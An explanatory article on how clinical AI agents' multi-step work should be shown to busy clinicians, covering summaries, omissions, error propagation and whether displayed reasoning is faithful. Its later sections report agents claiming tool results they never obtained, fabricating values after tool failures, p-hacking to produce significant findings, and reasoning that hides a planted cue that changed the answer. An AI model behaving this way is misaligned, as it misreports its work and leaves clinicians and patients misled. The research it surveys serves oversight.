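# How Much of an AI Agent's Work a Clinician Should See

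## What a clinical AI agent does before it answers

A clinical AI agent is software that works on a patient's case by choosing and carrying out steps, such as searching the medical record, running a calculation, reading an X-ray or looking up a guideline. When it finishes, it gives a clinician (the doctor, nurse or other professional treating the patient) a conclusion, often with a few paragraphs of explanation. The clinician remains responsible for what happens to the patient. But an agent can take dozens of steps in the time a person needs to read one or two, so somebody has to decide how much of that work the clinician sees, in what order and when.

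### A score, a reply, a run

The longest-established kind of medical AI performs one task. For example, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease takes a photograph of the retina and returns a grade. A doctor who doubts the grade can look at the photograph. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, classes such programs as task-specific models, which have a predefined input, a fixed output and no planning.

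A chatbot is more flexible and will answer nearly any medical question. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to respond to what a user types. It still gives one reply to each message, and that reply is all a clinician can check.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The user states a goal, and the model plans an action and writes a request for a tool, such as a database search, a calculator or a program that reads scans. Surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then either answers or requests another tool. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) uses this cycle to distinguish an agent from a single-turn chatbot. Fan and colleagues point out that the difference lies in the setup around the model, so the same language model can be a chatbot in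 one product and the controller of an agent in another.

An AI agent does more hidden work than a chatbot before it answers. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a 2026 primer for clinicians, counts a chatbot reply as a single inference event and an agent's output as the result of dozens, hundreds or thousands, whose content the user often never sees. If a chatbot recommends a drug dose, the doctor can look it up. An agent recommending the same dose may have relied on an estimate of kidney function, based on a blood result it found by searching a database. The dose can be right for that blood result even if the result is two years old.

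### Inside Vivaldi

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system called Vivaldi in enough detail that an outsider can follow a run from start to finish. It includes the written instructions for each part. Vivaldi interprets emergency department patients' vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, breathing rate and temperature) over a period of hours. It also receives the patient's age, complaint, medical history and medications. Five agents with separate roles do the work, and an orchestrator passes material between them. Because regulation ruled out live use, the team ran Vivaldi on the records of past emergency visits.

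A run starts with triage, the quick sorting of patients by urgency. TriageAgent uses ordinary code to compute standard warning numbers such as the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). A language model then reads the patient's history and sets warning thresholds for that patient, so someone with long-standing high blood pressure gets different limits from someone without it. If the temperatures run low, the model is instructed to consider that they came from an underarm thermometer, lower the fever threshold to match, and pass that inference on.

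DoctorAgent, which does the planning, writes an assessment with candidate diagnoses and estimates the patient's urgency, pain and length of stay. ConsultantAgent criticises the assessment and asks for further analyses. DoctorAgent then orders specific calculations, such as mean arterial pressure over the last 90 minutes with every dip below 65 flagged. CoderAgent writes a Python program for each order, and the system runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Each successful program yields a result, a short interpretation and any figures it drew. Vivaldi keeps the code so that somebody can audit it.

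DoctorAgent then looks at the new figures, scores each from 1 to 10 for relevance with a written reason, and keeps the top three from all rounds so far. It is told to drop plots that look normal unless they rule out a major concern. In the same pass, it records whether the evidence is now sufficient. If not, another round begins, up to a limit of three. The agent that proposed the diagnosis therefore also picks the figures that support it and decides when to stop looking, with ConsultantAgent as the only built-in check.

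SynthesizerAgent writes the report from the triage summary, an overview of the vital signs, short summaries of the successful calculations, the exchange between DoctorAgent and ConsultantAgent, and descriptions of the top-ranked figures. It does not receive failed calculations or discarded figures. Its instructions require it to adopt DoctorAgent's main judgements (urgency level, pain score and length of stay) unless there is an obvious inconsistency or error.

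Gabrielli and colleagues compared these agent runs with single replies from the same five language models working without tools. Arithmetic improved most clearly. Single replies were off by about 10 to 12 points on average for mean arterial pressure, and using code reduced the error to zero. Tasks that required judgement improved less or not at all. Estimates of length of stay got slightly worse, and the share of the most critical patients correctly identified rose from zero to only 30%.

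Six clinicians also rated the explanations, in 109 reviews. For the two models that work through a problem at length before replying, the relevance score fell from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100 when the model ran as an agent. For the other three, it rose from 87.0 to 97.4. With five models and two methods, each combination had only about eleven reviews, too few to judge any one model, but the results don't suggest that more steps reliably produce a better explanation.

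The runs were also slow, averaging about 190 seconds with Gemini 3 Pro and 478 with GPT 5.2, which kept writing ≤ where Python requires <= and then had to redo its programs. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found a similar tradeoff in two other agent systems built on older models, which were modestly more accurate but processed more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

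### Terms for the parts of a run

A *step* is one intermediate analysis, with its input, operation and result. In Vivaldi, one step consists of a set of blood-pressure readings, the program that processes them and the resulting number. The *trace* is the record of all the steps of one run, in order, so a full trace of a GPT 5.2 run would include every program that failed because of a ≤ symbol. Fan and colleagues want each tool call, retrieved source, intermediate output and revision recorded in a form that a clinician can review.

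A *logged action* is a part of the trace that the software recorded, such as a database query and its result, or CoderAgent's code and the number it produced. *Narrated reasoning* is the model's written account of why it did something, such as the reason DoctorAgent gives for scoring a figure 9. Anyone with the data can rerun the code, but the written reason has no equivalent test and may not match what produced the score.

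A *checkpoint* is a point where the agent stops and waits for a person to approve, correct or redirect it. Vivaldi has none between triage and report, which is normal for the field. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) found no human in the loop in about 86% of 49 systems. The reviewer at a checkpoint needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action and the unresolved uncertainty, according to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), and the authority to pause, reject or resume the run.

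*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers should stay alert to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents which ask for approval as they work make it harder to distinguish the user from the overseer. A busy doctor clicking "approve" is expected to guard against the bias while being the person most exposed to it.

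### A constructed example: forty steps in thirty seconds

The following case is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A 72-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease sees her general practitioner (GP) because she has been short of breath for three days. An agent with access to her record completes 40 steps in 30 seconds. Twelve fetch data, nine calculate, four examine images, eight search the medical literature and seven compare possible explanations. Step 4 fetches her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Step 11 uses it to estimate how well her kidneys filter. Seven later steps use that estimate, including those that calculate drug doses, assess the safety of the dye for a lung scan, and interpret a heart-strain marker that kidney disease raises by itself. The agent concludes that heart failure is the most likely cause and that a blood clot in the lung is less likely.

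At thirty seconds, the agent is much faster than Vivaldi, but the speed hardly matters here because a slower agent would leave the doctor just as much to read.

If it takes 20 seconds to read a step's input and output and compare both with the record, checking a run of 40 steps takes 13 minutes 20 seconds. De Dumast, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in clinical workload in UK primary care 2005–2019*, found that the average UK GP consultation lasted between 8.2 and 8.5 minutes in every year from 2011 to 2019. Checking the run would take more than one and a half times as long as the whole consultation, not counting any time spent with the patient.

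Other studies report longer visits. Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, recorded averages of 11 to 17 minutes across thirteen English practices in 2022 and 2023, and *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* gives 18 minutes for primary care in the United States. But very little of a visit is free for checking software. At the US Veterans Health Administration, in-person visits averaged 23.9 minutes, and *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports that 35% of that time went on the electronic record. That is roughly eight minutes for all record work, most of it documentation and chart review.

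Twenty seconds a step may be optimistic, too. Fletcher and colleagues found that consultations in which a cancer-risk tool raised an alert ran 3.96 minutes longer than others, after adjusting for factors such as time of day and whether the doctor was on the telephone. They did not adjust for how ill the patients were. Patients whose symptoms set off a cancer alert probably need more time anyway, so the alert can't account for all of the difference. Still, most of those consultations presumably involved one or two alerts, far fewer than forty.

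Is the checking worth the time? Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that all forty are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself forty times, about 0.45. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. The 2% is an assumption, and the answer moves a good deal with it. At 0.5% per step the figure is 18%, and at 5% it is 87%. For 95% of forty-step runs to be free of error, a step could fail only about once in 780 times.

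Independence is the weaker assumption, because an error in one step of an agent's work can make errors in other steps more likely. Fan and colleagues warn that mistakes in planning, retrieval, code or image analysis can spread through a workflow to the final output. Vivaldi's design allows this. CoderAgent is instructed not to recompute a number it has already received, so a wrong number passes to later steps unchecked, and a wrong inference about the thermometer would affect every later judgement about fever. In the constructed case, suppose step 4 fetches last year's creatinine result and misses last week's. Step 11 and the seven steps that depend on it would then be wrong too, so one mistake would produce nine wrong steps, eight of them correct operations on bad input.

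The effect on the 55% depends on what the 2% measures. If it is the chance that a step introduces a new error, the 55% doesn't change, but the average number of wrong steps per run rises above the simple model's 0.8 (40 × 0.02). If it is the chance that a step is wrong for any reason, clustered errors lower the 55% because more runs contain no errors. In the extreme case, where all forty steps are either right or wrong together, 98% of runs contain no errors and the other 2% are wrong at every step.

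The formula also doesn't account for whether an error matters. A later step may catch it. In the benchmarking study of two agent systems, internal safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations (statements the model made up), although many remained. The error may also be in a figure that nothing else uses. The chance of a wrong conclusion could therefore be far lower than the 55% chance of a mistake somewhere in the run.

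### Three ways to show the run

The simplest option is to show only the conclusion. The doctor reads "heart failure likely, clot less likely" in a few seconds and compares it with what she knows of the patient. She would catch an absurd conclusion this way, but she would almost certainly miss the old creatinine result, because heart failure is a sensible diagnosis for a breathless woman with kidney disease.

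At the other extreme, the agent can show its full trace. The old creatinine result appears at step 4, with its date if the log includes it, but the other thirty-nine steps are shown just as prominently. The doctor does not have 13 minutes to read them all, so she will skim, and what she notices will depend on where it appears in the list and how tired she is.

The remaining option is a summary with the steps beneath it. The doctor reads a short account and opens whichever parts she doubts, which designers call *drill-down*. Opening five steps takes her 1 minute 40 seconds, which she can spare. But with no hint about where the problem is, she has only a one-in-eight chance of opening step 4, and opening step 11 would show her a correct calculation. The summary needs to give her a reason to doubt the right line, for instance by printing the date of the blood test next to the kidney estimate.

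## What a summary keeps and what it drops

The doctor has about eight minutes for the whole consultation, so she needs a short summary, and five lines have to leave out most of a forty-step run. But every way of shortening a run can introduce its own kind of error, and she can't detect many of these errors from what is on the screen.

### How forty steps become five lines

When a language model writes a summary, it selects some results and leaves out the rest, ranks the ones it keeps, merges several results into one statement, and rewords what remains. It usually does all of this at once.

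Selecting what goes into a summary can leave out something a doctor wants to see. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on a summary tool built into the patient record at UC San Diego Health. One doctor complained that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes listed it. In Vivaldi, some selection happens before writing starts, because the agent that writes the report never receives failed calculations or discarded figures.

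Ranking also causes omissions, since a summary with room for five results leaves out the sixth. The right order depends on the reader. The San Diego tool used one fixed instruction for every department, and Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions, because emergency doctors and primary care doctors look for different things.

Merging can hide a disagreement. In the constructed case, suppose the chest X-ray shows clear lungs, which counts somewhat against heart failure, while the heart-strain marker is high, which counts for it. A summary might combine them as "imaging and blood tests are consistent with heart failure", and the doctor would never learn that the two results conflicted. Merging can also confuse earlier and later events. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, from 2025, reviewers twice found an interim plan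 presented as the follow-up plan. One of those summaries said the patient was waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, when the final plan was discharge. A model that joins two facts may also add a connection that isn't in the record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, also from 2025, describes a summary that said a diabetes drug was increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control.

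Rewording can turn a tentative finding into a definite one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", which became a definite diagnosis in the written note. Clinicians wrote that note, so people make this error too. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) reports a more dangerous version of the error. When a doctor on the phone mentioned a drug that was under consideration or ready to give, the AI summary sometimes listed it as given. A receiving hospital that believed the summary might not give the drug.

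A summary can also leave out analyses that the agent tried and abandoned. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls this "invisible forking". In one example, an analyst and an AI assistant try several versions of an analysis, end by restricting the data to continuously enrolled members, and find a 9% reduction with a p-value of 0.01 (a result that strong would turn up by chance about once in a hundred tests if there were no effect). The team reports that version and presents the exclusions as improvements in method. By default, the earlier attempts leave no auditable record. A complete trace of an agent's work does keep its abandoned analyses, but someone who reads only a summary that omits them can't tell they were tried, and neither can that team's readers.

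### Two calculations on the forty steps

Suppose exactly one of the forty steps is wrong, and the summary shows five steps chosen without regard to error. The chance that the faulty step is among them is

5 ÷ 40 = 0.125

or 12.5%. Seven times in eight, the doctor reads five correct steps. To have a 95% chance of seeing the faulty one, she would need to see 38 of the 40.

One mistake can make several steps wrong. The outdated creatinine result affected nine, and a random sample of five steps would include at least one of them about 74% of the time. This is of limited help, because the date of the blood test is in step 4, which the sample would include only one time in eight.

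The contents of a real summary aren't chosen at random. Software that looked for old results or conflicting sources could do much better than 12.5%, though other rules could do worse for some errors. For instance, Vivaldi's planner drops most normal-looking plots, so a step that wrongly made something look normal would probably not reach the report.

The other calculation concerns steps that work exactly as designed. Suppose the forty steps are independent tests, each looking for something that isn't there, and each with a 5% false-positive rate (the chance that a test comes up positive when there is nothing to find). The chance of at least one false positive is

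1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%, and on average there would be two. If the summary contains only the positive result, the doctor will probably read it as she would read a single test, for which the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

The constructed run has fewer than forty real tests, because fetching a record or searching the literature doesn't count as one. The nine calculations and four image examinations alone give a 49% chance of at least one false positive. Tests on the same patient also tend to overlap, which lowers the chance further. A doctor can't make these adjustments unless she knows how many analyses the agent ran, so the summary should include that number. She or the software can then apply a standard correction. For forty tests, dividing the 5% threshold by forty, so that a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00125, brings the chance of any false positive back down to about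 5%.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents received simulated data where every true effect was zero and were asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

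Some of the agents corrected for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem, because which tests they counted also depended on what they had seen in the data. For a clinical summary, this suggests that the software should take the count from its own log, not from the model's account of its work. The request in this experiment was leading, and the data were not medical. "Why is this patient breathless?" is a fairer question, but it still invites the agent to report a finding.

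A polished final report gives a reader little basis for judging the work behind it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that were assigned different personas and reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Most of the analyses looked defensible by themselves, but the reviewers couldn't see how many other defensible analyses there were.

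*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) proposes that every AI-generated analysis come with results from the alternative versions, which is reasonable for a research paper but far too much for a consultation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) makes a lighter suggestion, that researchers list the important alternatives they considered but did not use and briefly say why. An agent could do this in one line of its summary.

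### How much real summaries leave out

Nobody seems to have measured omissions in summaries of clinical agents' runs on any scale. Studies have measured them in AI summaries of patient records, the nearest equivalent, and most found more omissions than invented statements.

In the San Diego study, ten doctors wrote comments on 147 summaries. Reviewers counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations. The 46 comments cover only omissions that the doctors noticed and wrote down. The tool also ran an old model, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with room for only a few notes at a time. Another 27 comments concerned that kind of limit.

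Published rates of omission and hallucination vary widely. Kahl and colleagues cite one study of 450 notes with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, while in the emergency department study 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers count. The 47% is the share of summaries with at least one omission, and a long summary has many chances to contain one. The 42% should also be read with care, because in 15 instances the model had filled in words blacked out to protect the patient's privacy.

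Length also matters. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the open model Llama 3.3 summarise five kinds of medical text and used GPT-5 to label the important sentences that were missing.

| Source text | Compression | Sentences labelled important but missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.6× | 9.3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8× | 11.4% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 6.7× | 48.6% |
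| Notes for discharge summaries | 10.0× | 61.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9× | 43.5% |

GPT-5's standard of importance looks generous, since a summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly restate 61% of it. Still, lightly compressed texts lost far less than heavily compressed ones. Cutting forty steps to five is 8× compression, which is in the heavy range, although steps and sentences are different units.

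In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include in their own summaries. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions that were not in the training data, then used the program to look for sentences that doctors would have included but Gemini left out. Two clinicians made the final judgement on the ten most likely omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.84.

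The true number of omissions could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary. It could also be lower, because the candidates included no decoys to test how readily the clinicians would confirm an omission. About half of the confirmed omissions had only one clinician's support, so what counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion.

Bedi and colleagues asked three clinicians to look for important missing content across 75 reviews, with the source text available. Without help, the clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions. With software that flagged likely omissions, coverage rose to 79.0%, but that figure includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians' own highlights covered only 60.3%, and that increase could be due to chance. A review took over 11 minutes with or without the software, which is longer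 than an average GP consultation.

A second AI system is no easy substitute. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an AI judge that compares a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Each judge scored a flawed note and an otherwise identical clean one, and the researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower, with 0.5 equal to chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The researchers' explanation is that an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the judge no text to check. Detection of omissions improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

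It is less clear that people have the same weakness. Kahl and colleagues and Lin and colleagues describe omissions as harder to detect than hallucinations. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

Human summaries are also incomplete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the comparison of AI and clinician summaries, raters scored the AI version higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less. A doctor who reads an AI summary may miss no more than she would by reading a colleague's. But the colleague has usually met the patient and can answer questions about what the note left out.

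### Reading the summary first

A summary also changes how clinicians read everything else. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied 16 professionals who work in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling. Each reviewed a year of synthetic data on activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time for six invented patients at risk of heart disease, and adjusted an exercise plan for each patient. They saw charts alone for three patients and the same types of charts with AI summaries for the other three. The order of the two conditions was random.

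The summaries made no statistically significant difference to usability or workload. Average usability was 90.63 out of 100 with summaries and 85.94 without. Average workload, on a standard questionnaire where lower is better, was 24.53 with summaries and 27.40 without. The paper describes the workload reduction as about 3.9 points, but its own averages differ by 2.87. With only 16 people and no strict time limit, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In interviews, 15 of the 16 described the summaries as helpful.

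In the interviews, many participants also described a new reading order, starting with the summary and then confirming details in particular charts. One said "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it", which would leave more time for the patient. Pakianathan and colleagues describe the summaries as anchors for exploring the data.

This could be checking or confirmation bias. It counts as checking if the reader would notice a chart that contradicted the summary, and at least one participant noticed a mistake about the stage of a patient's high blood pressure. It is closer to confirmation bias if she opens only the charts the summary mentions and stops once they roughly agree. The study can't distinguish the two, because the researchers planted no errors and the summaries were mostly accurate. Participants' trust in a summary correlated with confidence in their final plan, but we would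 expect that with either habit.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians tended to accept an AI's answer uncritically when it agreed with their first assessment, and "false confirmation" affected an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. Pakianathan's participants were in a similar situation, except that many of them took their first view from the summary instead of forming it beforehand.

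A clinician who confirms a summary by checking each line against the chart can catch a wrong average, but she will probably miss nearly everything the summary leaves out. If it omits the month when the patient stopped sleeping, she has no line to check against the chart. The clinicians in Bedi's study missed half the omissions even though they were looking for them, and someone who is only confirming would presumably find fewer.

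### Putting each section beside its chart

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-page editor built to make confirmation quicker by placing the evidence next to the text. The editor is for reports on how well patients with long-term conditions are following their treatment. A language model drafts each section in a fixed order (what happened, why it matters, what to do next) beside a chart of the relevant data. The draft has to include a note of any missing data. The doctor edits the text in place and approves the report before it goes to the patient.

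Three doctors used the editor on 24 cases and rated each draft from 1 to 10 on twelve qualities, where 5 meant as good as the reports they usually write by hand. The average rating was 4.86. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety concern. Their rating for time saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5, so they perceived no time savings. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The doctors were still responsible for the whole report, so they checked every word, however good the draft was.

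These results don't show whether the charts helped, including whether a chart beside the text helps a doctor catch a wrong sentence. No doctor used a version without charts or with the charts on another page, and no draft contained a planted error. The doctors rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, slightly above their usual method, but that is an opinion about convenience. Also, a section that the model never drafts has no chart beside it.

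In the constructed case, a graph of creatinine next to the kidney estimate could expose the mistake at a glance, because last week's result would appear to the right of the one the agent used. This works only if the software draws the graph from the full patient record. If it uses only the data the agent fetched, the graph will match the text because both will be missing last week's result.

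## Whether the displayed steps are a true record

A doctor who opens the summary and reads the steps beneath it will probably take them for a record of what the agent did. But a displayed step may never have happened, or may have happened differently. It may also have been wrong, or have been right but made no difference to the answer. The software's log can usually show whether a step happened and often whether it was correct, but finding out whether it influenced the answer requires an experiment.

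### One kidney calculation

Take step 11 of the constructed case, the kidney estimate. Suppose the log shows an age of 72, a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL and an estimate of 53. It also names the formula, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which is one of several in common use. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7, the equation is

estimate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)⁻¹·² × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.012

Entering 1.1 and 72 gives 53, so the arithmetic is right. Software can repeat every calculation in a run this way almost instantly, and the doctor only needs to hear about the ones that don't match.

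The input needs a separate check. The log entry for step 4 gives the value and date of the creatinine result it fetched. The doctor or the software can compare these with the patient's record, where they would find last week's result. If that result was 1.9, the same formula gives an estimate of 28, so the original estimate was nearly twice as high as it should be, even though the calculation was correct.

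It is harder to find out whether the 53 influenced the diagnosis. The log shows that seven later steps received it, but not what the agent would have concluded without it. Somebody would have to run those steps again with 28, preferably several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system with a similar test built in. Its agents alter or remove a clinical finding, diagnose the edited case and measure how much the model's confidence in the diagnosis changes. In the constructed case, rerunning the steps with 28 might well change a drug dose but leave "heart failure likely" as it was.

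Suppose the trace also contains a sentence from the model: "The raised heart-strain marker points to heart failure because her kidney function is only mildly reduced." The doctor can check the facts against the log and judge whether the argument is medically sound. It is sound with a kidney function estimate of 53. With an estimate of 28, the marker would be weaker evidence, since kidney disease raises it by itself. But she can't check whether this argument led the model to its diagnosis, because the model could have written the same sentence after reaching the diagnosis for some other reason.

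### Steps that never ran, and tools that returned bad data

An interface that builds its list of steps from the model's text instead of the software's log can show steps that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 agents with simulated tools for weather, calendars, shopping and patient records. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool. Much of this happened because the surrounding software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run before the tool could start.

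Most of these models are old and they all ran in the same setup, so the rates may not carry over to current products. But people are not good at spotting the problem without a log. Three annotators judged 100 of the runs by hand, with only a description of the task to compare each result with, and in eight cases the majority accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool. The log makes the check trivial. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached, when the logged call contained no attachment.

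A tool can also run and return something useless. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that its tool then failed to supply. When the tool reported an error, every reply stated that no value was available. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a blacked-out value, 45.3% of replies gave a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it. For out-of-date or expired data, the kind of failure closest to the old creatinine result, 18.6% did so. Each percentage comes from only 86 requests.

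One added instruction in that study cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by making the model state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked. An interface could show that status beside each step. This probably wouldn't help with the creatinine, because the retrieval worked and the database returned a genuine result.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested automatic checks on a similar problem. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750. Across four models, 38.3% of runs with incomplete or distorted data ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The researchers added a monitor that searches the tool outputs for the values in the answer, recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved, and uses a second language model to check the run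 for errors. Across all types of tool failure, the monitor cut the rate of such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

But recalculating from half the rows gives 32,000 again, just as repeating step 11 gives 53 again. As with the creatinine graph, the software can catch either mistake only by using the full data.

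Errors in the input are worth checking for. When Gurram replaced one input of an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Even a correct step doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) repeated 11,007 calls that agents had made to a chemistry simulator and compared two ways of giving the agents the simulator's long reports. The agents computed the right value about as often with both methods, but gave it as their answer less often with one of them. A reader who found the right value in the log would have had no reason to suspect that the answer was wrong.

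### Planting a cue

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Nobody can read this directly from a model's output, so researchers usually test it by introducing a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how this is done for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes on the way to its answer. Researchers ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, they count the reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it doesn't.

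Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known use of this test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before replying. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that disclosure rates in the Anthropic study were often below 20%.

Results on medical questions are similar. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may have treated it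 as an instruction. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses cues closer to what a doctor might hear, such as a colleague's opinion or a local practice. Its scoring also distinguishes a cue that changed the answer from one the model mentioned only afterwards, to check an answer it had already reached on clinical grounds.

Afolabi and colleagues also used deletion to test whether the reasoning steps influenced the answer. Each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on, and the researchers blanked out those quotations one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The other 90% of steps may still have mattered, because a diagnosis based on five findings can often be reached without any one of them. The researchers treat the 10% as a lower bound.

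Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the largest of these medical tests, with 8,627 questions. They added one sentence to each question, either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or an unsupported claim that the wrong option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they then checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the added sentence.

| Model | Added sentence | Chose the wrong option | Response didn't mention the sentence |
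|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Invented evidence | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented evidence | 43% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Invented evidence | 21% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% |

The bare assertion influenced the models more than the invented evidence did, but they mentioned it less often in their responses. Among responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong answer, compared with only 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention the invented evidence. A doctor reading a response that mentions no outside influence can't tell which of these cases she is looking at.

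Real patient records contain assertions of this kind. A mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it reads as established history. In the constructed case, an old note with the words "known heart failure" could push the agent towards that diagnosis, but its explanation might cite only the X-ray and the heart-strain marker.

The models mentioned the added sentence more often in their hidden reasoning than in their responses. The two that expose their full reasoning left it out of only 2% to 19% of traces. A second AI reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning caught 78% of the steered answers, with false alarms on 5% of clean ones, while the best result from reading any model's response was 32%. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the second AI's guidance from the same data they tested it on. More importantly for a hospital, the companies that make the strongest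 models don't release the full reasoning, so a clinical product built on one of them may have only the response to show. Even with full access, reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### What an omission means

Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This argument has some merit. A colleague's remark may well have swayed a doctor who writes "clot unlikely, oxygen normal, no leg swelling", but her note can still give reasons she really used. The cue test shows that an explanation left out something that moved the answer, but not that everything else in the explanation is false.

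Linzmayer and Elhadad have some evidence that the reasoning affects the answer even when it doesn't mention the planted sentence. They took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the planted answer. When the planted sentence contained invented evidence, the model typically gave the planted answer half the time once about a third of the trace was kept. When the sentence was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the trace, although part of that delay could be the ordinary tendency to commit to an answer late.

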